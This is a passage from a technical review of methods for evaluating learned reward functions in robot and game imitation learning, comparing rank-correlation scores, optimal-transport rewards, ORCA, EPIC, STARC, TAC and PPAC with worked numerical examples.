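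An agent that moves steadily forward gets a reward of 1, whether it goes from 10% to 20% of the task or from 10% to 90%. Tasks therefore don't need a common scale, but the reward doesn't reflect how much progress the agent makes.

Maksyuta and colleagues tested the method on three levels of Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle game, and on the opening of a Kirby game. These are the average success rates over five training runs:

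| Reward | Catrap level 2 | Catrap level 4 | Catrap level 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho from an untrained model | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | – |
| Success only | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Rank-Then-Act | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |

On Catrap, the learned reward worked better than the game's own success signal, probably because the agent rarely completed a level by chance. The success signal worked much better on Kirby. Results also varied a lot between runs. On level 4, Rank-Then-Act's success rate had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

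The same work contains some evidence on the question Ma and colleagues' experiment left open, since it used different ranking models on the same task. Maksyuta and colleagues measured how well each model ordered expert frames from each level, and separately trained agents with rewards from models that had learned from the same kinds of video. Assuming that the models were the same in both tests, the results are:

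| Ranking model learned from | Level 2: rho, success | Level 4: rho, success | Level 6: rho, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | −0.09, 47% | 0.04, 0% | −0.07, 4% |
| Other Game Boy games | 0.31, 100% | 0.43, 47% | 0.41, 60% |
| A full run of Catrap | 0.35, 100% | 0.80, 47% | 0.72, 60% |

Agents did much better when rho rose from about zero to between 0.3 and 0.4. But on levels 4 and 6, the model that had seen Catrap had a far higher rho than the one that hadn't, and the agents did equally well. With only three training runs for each trained model, this experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, like the seven robot tasks, it suggests that a score near zero is a bad sign, while differences between higher scores are much less informative.

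A model trained on simulated robot-arm videos did even better on level 4, with a success rate of 87%. These videos are unlikely to have taught it much about solving Catrap. Perhaps part of the benefit comes from something more general, such as rewarding purposeful movement over going back and forth.

Rewarding order within a short window can also encourage cycles. Suppose a robot repeatedly drops a cup over 3 frames and lifts it again over the next 12. If the program checks at the end of each lift and the model orders the frames perfectly by the cup's height, the reward is about 0.95 every time, although the robot makes no overall progress. A reward for the change in height would sum to 0 over each cycle.

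Maksyuta and colleagues looked for this problem by joining forward and reversed segments of expert recordings into cycles. With one-second windows, the accumulated reward kept rising even though there was no overall progress. With windows of three to five seconds it levelled off or fell, and with longer windows it stayed near zero. Very short windows also made the agents worse. On level 2 of Catrap, the success rate was 73% with five frames per window and 100% with 15 or 25.

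Rank-Then-Act has the same weakness in unfamiliar states as Rank2Reward. A model trained on a different level gave a reward of 0.66 to an agent that walked into a dead end. In Kirby, where the background moves, another model gave a reward of only 0.15 for clear progress. On Meta-World tasks, Rank-Then-Act did better than Rank2Reward without its classifier, but worse than methods with a classifier. Maksyuta and colleagues attribute this partly to high scores for movements that look plausible but don't complete the task. With a GAIL-style classifier added, Rank-Then-Act was comparable to Rank2Reward, and it used one ranking model for all the tasks, while Rank2Reward needs a new one for each.

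### Does the reward need to follow the order at all?

All the methods so far learn from the order of the expert's frames. A simpler approach is to reward the robot for being close to any state in the demonstration:

$$\hat r(s) = -\min_{s^e}\,\text{distance}(s, s^e)$$

where $s^e$ ranges over the expert's states. On the demonstration itself, this distance is 0 in every frame. The reward is completely flat, so under the rule that constant predictions score 0, it has the same VOC as the all-zero reward.

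Dong, Omori and Ross, in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, compared this nearest-state reward with three others on 32 benchmarks. The first uses *optimal transport*, which matches the robot's whole run to the whole demonstration so that the total distance between matched states is as small as possible. Every state in the run has equal weight in the matching, as does every state in the demonstration. A state's reward is lower when its matches are further away. The second, TemporalOT, is a variant that only allows matches between states at similar times. The third, segment matching, compares each state with the part of the demonstration at the same relative time, without searching for the best overall matching.

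In 23 of the benchmarks, the policy learned from a fixed set of recordings with one expert demonstration. In the other nine, all from Meta-World, a simulated robot arm had to learn by trial and error with two demonstrations. The table below shows average scores for IQL and ReBRAC, two algorithms for learning from fixed recordings, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about expert level. The last column shows the average success rate.

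| Reward | IQL, 23 datasets | ReBRAC, 9 datasets | Trial and error, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest expert state | 52.7 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Optimal transport | 51.5 | 83.6 | 43.5% |
| TemporalOT | 53.0 | 84.3 | 50.0% |
| Segment matching, smoothed | 53.3 | 84.3 | 48.8% |
| True reward | 54.2 | 88.5 | 20.8% |

With fixed recordings, ignoring order reduced performance very little. The nearest-state reward slightly outperformed optimal transport with both algorithms, and the best methods that used time beat the nearest-state reward by less than one point. A high VOC therefore isn't necessary for a useful reward, at least in this setting. Order mattered more when there were more demonstrations. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from one to 20, performance declined for the two rewards that ignore time but did not decline for the other two. With many demonstrations,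 a state is more likely to be close to an expert state from the wrong stage of the task.

The nearest-state reward failed on every task when robots learned by trial and error, probably because a robot that never moves stays close to the start of the demonstration and gets almost the highest possible reward. This is less of a problem when learning from recordings of robots already doing something.

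Optimal transport also ignores order but still succeeded 43.5% of the time, so Dong and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that following the order is essential for trial-and-error learning. Optimal transport differs in having to match every part of the demonstration to something. If the robot stays at the start, the later expert states have only distant matches, and the reward falls. Covering the whole demonstration may therefore matter more than following its order, at least on these tasks.

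The advantage of adding time to optimal transport also varies between experiments. Fu, Zhang and colleagues introduced TemporalOT in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* because ordinary optimal transport can't distinguish a robot that waits and then advances from one that advances and then goes back. If the expert's states are A, A, B, then A, A, B and A, B, A match them equally well. On the same nine Meta-World tasks, Fu and colleagues reported success rates of 61.1% for TemporalOT and 35.5% for the better of two versions of ordinary optimal transport. When Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison, the gap shrank from about 26 percentage points to about 6.

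TemporalOT and segment matching both assume that the robot moves at about the same pace as the expert. This assumption can fail, for example when the expert pauses for a long time before picking up a tool. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* that TemporalOT can then give a slow robot that never reaches the later stages a higher reward than one that finishes the task. Letting the matching stretch or compress time doesn't solve the problem, because a robot can wait at an intermediate stage and rush through the rest in the last few frames.

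Their own reward, ORCA, treats each frame of the demonstration as a subgoal and estimates the probability that the robot has reached all of them in order, at whatever pace. If $P_{t,j}$ is the probability that the robot is at subgoal $j$ at time $t$, the probability that it has covered the first $j$ subgoals in order is

$$C_{t,j} = \max\big(C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\big)$$

The first term keeps credit for what the robot has already done, and the second gives credit for a new subgoal only if the earlier ones are complete. With $n$ subgoals, the reward at time $t$ is $C_{t,n-1}P_{t,n}$, so the robot earns a high reward only if it has completed the earlier subgoals and is at the final one.

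Suppose there are three subgoals, and $P$ is 0.9 for the one the robot is at and 0.1 for the others. A robot that visits them in order gets rewards of 0.009, 0.081 and 0.729. The reward rises at every step, so it would have a perfect VOC on this demonstration, whereas the nearest-state reward would be flat. If the robot swaps the first two subgoals, the reward at the end is only 0.081.

On Meta-World tasks with misaligned demonstrations, agents trained with ORCA had an average return of 0.50, where 1 is the expert's return. The best method that matches individual frames reached 0.11. On four simulated humanoid tasks, ORCA raised the average return from 6.55 to 43.3.

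Huey and colleagues first trained the agents with a reward that assumes the timing is right, such as TemporalOT, and then with ORCA. Without the first stage, ORCA can lead an agent to cover most subgoals quickly and neglect a few important ones. On the button-pressing task, the return was 0.10 with TemporalOT alone, 0.45 with ORCA alone and 0.62 with TemporalOT followed by ORCA.

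## How does it compare with other ways of evaluating a reward?

VOC needs only a recording of an expert. Other tests need more, such as the true reward, people's rankings of several attempts, or a simulator. But some of them can detect faults that VOC can't, such as a goal reward that is too small or a huge reward in a state the expert never visits.

### Distance from a known reward

On benchmarks, researchers often know the true reward, so they can measure how far the learned reward is from it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for this called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Before measuring the distance, EPIC removes differences due to positive scaling or potential-based shaping. These differences would make a direct comparison misleading because they don't affect the optimal policies.

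The first step, *canonicalisation*, converts each reward function $R$ to a standard form, which is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with action $a$, the standard form is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are two states and an action drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the potential of $s'$, the reward for arriving there goes up, but the average reward for leaving goes down, and the two changes cancel. The same happens for $s$.

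The second step calculates Pearson's correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of steps, the *coverage distribution*. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

In the earlier example, shaping turned an expert's rewards of 1, 2 and 3 into 5, 3 and −2. Suppose the original reward depends only on which of the four states the agent enters, with 0 for the first state, and that all four are equally likely in the random draws. Without discounting, the shaped rewards become:

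| Step | Shaped reward | Plus average for leaving the new state | Minus average for leaving the old state | Minus overall average | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.25 | 3.75 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | −1.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 3.75 | −1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The original rewards have the same canonical form, so the EPIC distance is 0. Without canonicalisation, the correlation over these three steps would be −0.97 and the distance 0.99.

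EPIC also accounts for the sizes of rewards. Suppose the true rewards for states A, B, C and G are 0, 1, 2 and 300, and the learned ones are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their rank correlation is 1, but their EPIC distance is 0.33 if all steps between the four states count equally. Changing the reward for G from 19 to 21 reverses the best behaviour when the discount factor is 0.9, yet the EPIC distance between those two reward functions is only 0.005. Such a small distance is reasonable because the wrong choice loses little reward. If G is truly worth 21, an agent in C that never goes to G gets a discounted return of 20 instead of 20.9, whereas if G is worth 300, it gets 20 instead of 272.

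This loss, measured by the true reward, is the *regret* of following the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that it is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ is large if the optimal policies often take steps that are rare in the coverage distribution. The regret therefore goes to zero as the distance does, but the bound can be very loose. On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions and uniform coverage, $K$ can be as high as 40,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound then multiplies the distance by up to 6.4 million times the size of the reward.

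Many image-based rewards depend only on the frame that the robot reaches. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this makes the EPIC distance much simpler to calculate, because canonicalisation only subtracts a constant and EPIC uses the ordinary correlation between the two rewards. Suppose the true reward is 1 on the last of 30 expert frames and 0 before, while the learned reward equals progress. Over these frames, the correlation is 0.31 and the EPIC distance is 0.59, even though the learned reward has a perfect VOC. If the developers kept the true reward and used progress only as a shaping potential, the distance would be 0.

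### Low error and high regret

Knowing the true reward doesn't help much if the test covers only the expert's states. Gleave and colleagues show this in a simulated maze where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a target. They measured EPIC distances on steps taken by a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They also trained policies on each reward and measured the true return:

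| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
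| Mirage | 0.017 | < 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

(Adversarial IRL is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that trains a reward and a policy together.)

The researchers designed Mirage to defeat their test. It is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The expert never goes there, so on the expert's steps Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward, within the error of the estimate. Only the mixture reveals the difference, because it both gets around the wall and strays from the direct route.

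Measuring error on any fixed set of data has the same problem. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that accuracy on a test set guarantees accuracy only on similar data, while an agent that optimises the learned reward moves to different states. Suppose state D, from the earlier example, has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1,000. If D makes up one in 100,000 frames of the data and the learned reward is exact everywhere else, the average error is only 0.01. An agent in B will still go to D and stay there, earning a true return of 1 instead of 245.8. It spends 90% of its discounted time in D, so the average error over the states it visits, weighted by discounted time, is 900.

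The adversarial methods in the maze seem to have had this problem too. The policies that Gleave and colleagues trained alongside the two rewards did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The researchers suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps the first policies took but not for those the later ones took. A test on the first policies' behaviour could have missed the problem.

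### Using the environment's dynamics

Canonicalisation in EPIC uses the reward for impossible steps, such as a jump from the start of a maze to its end. A neural network that has learned only from real steps may output almost anything for these. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this as a source of inaccurate values and proposes an alternative, DARD, which draws states according to the environment's dynamics:

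$$C_{\text{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. The last term may still include an impossible step, from $S'$ to $S''$, but both states are close to the step being evaluated.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) goes further and gives a distance of 0 to rewards that differ only in how they divide the same average among an action's possible outcomes. The earlier additions to the rewards for carrying and dropping a cup cancelled out on average, so STARC ignores them, while EPIC and DARD generally don't. Ignoring them is safe only if the cup slips as often where the robot will work as in the environment used for the comparison.

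One way to calculate the standard form in STARC is to choose any policy $\pi$ and use

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

This is the advantage of action $a$, and shaping doesn't change it. The method therefore compares how good every action is under each reward function, including actions the expert never takes. It then divides each standard form by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

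Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds on regret for environments with finitely many states and actions. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and $d$ the STARC distance. If the learned reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs at most

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d$$

where $U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. The lower bound has the same form with a smaller constant $L$. For any two rewards there is at least one such switch that costs $L$ times the range times $d$ or more. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret, and the distance is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

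EPIC has no such guarantee. Its bound on regret depends on the size of the true reward, not on the gap between the best and worst policies. Shaping can make individual rewards in the thousands while the returns of all policies from the same start differ by at most 1. EPIC's bound would then allow a regret far larger than any policy could incur.

STARC also did better in the researchers' experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. In one case, changing the formulas EPIC uses to measure size and distance made an even bigger difference, lowering its correlation to 0.052.

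In larger environments, researchers must estimate the distance from samples, and random errors can add up. On a simulated two-jointed arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, when the correct distance is 0. Their estimates still put the four test rewards in the expected order. Wang and colleagues found that even the order was wrong in a test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A shaped version of the true reward had a distance of 0.67, while a reward that also included a small bonus for an unrelated goal had a distance of 0.25.

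### The order of frames under the true reward

Researchers who know the true reward can also rank-correlate the learned reward with it instead of with elapsed time. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small network that predicts rewards from two camera images and a task description. The network learned from pairs of states in 24 simulated tasks, using the simulator's reward to determine which state was better. The training data included random movements as well as expert ones, so the network also learned about states an expert wouldn't visit.

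For each task, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau between predicted and true rewards on ten expert runs and ten random runs. The average was 0.94 on expert runs but 0.82 overall, which implies about 0.70 on random runs. Rewards in random runs stay low and differ less, so they are harder to rank. But a robot that learns from scratch begins with random movements, so testing only on expert runs would overstate the learned reward's accuracy.

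The difference was larger on closing a drawer, a task the network hadn't seen. Tau on expert runs was still 0.72, but the network put only 51% of pairs of states from this task in the right order, about the same as guessing. The simulator's reward for this task is almost always zero during random movements, which the researchers think explains most of the drop.

In its standard form, tau counts all pairs of frames. *Rewarding DINO* prints this formula, but its text wrongly says that tau considers only consecutive pairs, and that a tau of 0.5 means 75% of these are in the right order. For the outputs 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9, tau is 0.78, but it would be −0.11 if only consecutive pairs counted. Tau on a single run can still be a harder test than pairwise accuracy across runs, because states from one run tend to have more similar rewards, and because the pairwise test left out pairs whose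 rewards differed by less than 1% of the range.

Krack and colleagues justify learning only the order by noting that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policies. This argument doesn't cover every change that preserves the order of states, as the goal rewards of 3 and 300 show. They avoid the problem when training policies by using the network's output only as a shaping potential and keeping the simulator's success signal as the reward. Most of the eight tasks they tried could be solved with this shaping or with the simulator's detailed reward, but not with the success signal alone.

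### Ranking whole trajectories

An expert can say which of two attempts was better even when the true reward is unknown. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well the preferences implied by a reward function match the expert's, on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, one run might stay in C while another goes on to G. Under the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first run has the higher return, but any expert who wants the task finished would prefer the second. VOC can't detect this mismatch because it doesn't compare the two runs.

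Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether TAC helps people write reward functions in a user study where practitioners designed rewards for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. When practitioners received repeated feedback from TAC, their rewards led to better performance and they reported less mental effort than when they worked without it. The work was still laborious, so the researchers also developed Soft-TAC, a version that can serve directly as a network's training objective. On three robot tasks, rewards trained this way did as well as or better than rewards trained with the usual objective for preferences.

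Shaping also affects comparisons between runs less than it affects VOC, but it can still reverse them. When rewards are discounted and runs never end, shaping lowers each return by the potential of the starting state. If two runs have returns of 5 and 3 and their starting states have potentials of 4 and 0, the returns become 1 and 3, and the preference reverses. An evaluator can prevent this by comparing only runs that start from the same state.

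People can also rate each run on its own, for instance as bad, neutral or good. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, train a reward on such ratings. At each training step, their program takes one run from each rating class, ranks the runs by predicted return, and minimises the average squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. With $n$ classes and exact ranks, Spearman's rho is

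$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times \text{average squared difference}}{n^2-1}$$

so the training maximises the statistic that is often used for VOC. But here it compares the returns of different runs, not the outputs for frames within one run.

This difference matters for a reward that only measures elapsed time. Such a reward has a perfect VOC on any expert video, but it gives all runs of the same length the same undiscounted return, so it can't distinguish a good run from a bad one. If the lengths differ, the longer run gets the higher return.

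Elapsed time can also provide a ranking *between* runs. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, the method behind the earlier bandit example. It learns a reward that gives higher-ranked runs a higher return. In one experiment, the researchers recorded an agent at successive points in its training on three simulated robots and ranked the runs by time, assuming that later ones were better. In most cases, policies trained on the resulting reward did about as well as those trained on a reward learned from the true ranking. An agent sometimes gets worse during training, which makes some of these rankings wrong, but in a separate test T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

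T-REX also uses some of the order within runs. For most of its Atari games, it compares a short piece of a worse run with a piece of a better run that starts no earlier. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing pieces at random, probably in part because it encourages rewards that increase as the game progresses. In Pong, however, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

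If the true reward is known, a researcher can compare returns directly. For five methods on seven simulated tasks, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FOUNDER*, correlated the average learned reward of each run with its average true reward. The paper's method, also called FOUNDER, rewards a robot for reducing the predicted number of steps to the goal. It had the highest correlation, 0.54, and produced the best policies. But the correlation didn't rank the other methods reliably. A method with a correlation of 0.05 had a slightly higher average policy score (0.59) than one with a correlation of 0.40 (0.57). This comparison is only approximate because the policy scores cover 19 tasks, not just the seven used for the correlations.

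### Generating a ranking of policies

A collection of good and bad runs may not include anything in between. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang and colleagues propose a way to fill the gap, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). It starts from pairs of preferred and rejected runs with the same starting state, and assumes that the preferred runs come from an optimal expert. The procedure is:

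1. Use the preferred runs to estimate $Q^E(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert.
2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected runs.
3. Make each new policy by increasing the probability of actions with a high $Q^E$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^E(s,a)-\hat V^{\pi}(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

4. Run a selection of these policies from each starting state and rank them by their return under the learned reward.
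5. Calculate Spearman's rho between this ranking and the order in which the policies were made, and average it over the starting states.

In step 3, $\hat V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of $Q^E$ over the old policy's actions, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the changes. Suppose two actions have $Q^E$ values of 1 and 0, and the first policy chooses between them at random. With $\alpha = 1$, successive policies take the better action 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% of the time. A good reward should give each policy a higher return than the one before.

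Wang and colleagues prove that each policy is better than the last under the true reward, even though nobody knows that reward. But the proof requires the exact $Q^E$, which demonstrations alone can't provide. If they could, anyone who knew the environment's dynamics could calculate the true reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $Q^E$, but demonstrations don't determine the reward, as discussed earlier.

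An incorrect estimate can break the guarantee. Suppose three actions are truly worth 1, 0.5 and 0, but the estimates are 1, 0 and 0.5. The expert always takes the first action, so the expert's runs contain no evidence of the mistake. If the first policy takes the three actions 1%, 49% and 50% of the time, the update shifts probability from the second action to the third, and the average true reward falls from about 0.26 to 0.20. PPAC would then penalise a correct reward for ranking these two policies correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poor estimates undermine the guarantee, and that a high score gives no information about behaviour outside the runs provided.

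The tests of PPAC used HalfCheetah and a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door. In the grid world, the true reward and its shaped version both scored 0.98 on PPAC. Adding a small bonus for an unrelated goal lowered the score to 0.64, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.48. TAC gave all four rewards a perfect 1. The pattern was the same in HalfCheetah. But TAC had only runs from an expert and a medium policy to compare, and it might have done better with runs of more varied quality.

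A constant reward scored −0.94 in the grid world. Wang and colleagues call this reward uninformative, which would suggest a score near 0. The score is probably negative because better policies reach the goal sooner and so collect a positive constant fewer times. If so, the score is right, because an agent trained on this reward would avoid the goal. A negative constant would penalise each step and should score about 0.94. Adding a constant to a reward can therefore change its PPAC when runs end at the goal, although Wang and colleagues claim it can't.

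### The same faults under each test

The table compares the tests on the examples used throughout this section: a reward of 3 for G where the true reward is 300, a mistaken reward of 1,000 in D, and shaping that reverses the order of the rewards but leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

| Test | What it needs | G worth 3, not 300 | 1,000 in D | Harmless shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | expert recordings | misses it | misses it | wrongly rejects it |
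| Rank correlation with the true reward | true reward for each frame | misses it | detects it if the recordings include D | wrongly rejects it |
| EPIC | true reward, a broad set of steps | detects it | detects it if the steps include D | accepts it |
| STARC | true reward, access to the environment | detects it | detects it | accepts it, though estimates may be too high |
| TAC | an expert's preferences between runs | detects it if a run stays in C | detects it if a run goes to D | accepts it if runs start in the same state |
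| PPAC | preferred and rejected runs, a way to run policies | detects it if one of the policies tends to stay in C | detects it if one of the policies goes to D | accepts it |
| Training a policy | a robot or simulator, a way to judge success | detects it | detects it if the agent finds D | accepts it |

Evaluating a reward by training a policy on it can also give a good result for a bad reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. EPIC could detect this error without changing the environment, because it also compares the rewards for B and C.

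For most collections of robot videos, nobody has the true reward, and the evaluator may not have the robot either. Without the robot, PPAC is impossible because it has to run its policies. TAC is still possible if the collection includes some failed or partial attempts and someone is willing to compare them. Ten attempts at the same task provide 45 pairs to compare, and even one attempt that stops just short of the goal allows a test that an expert recording doesn't.
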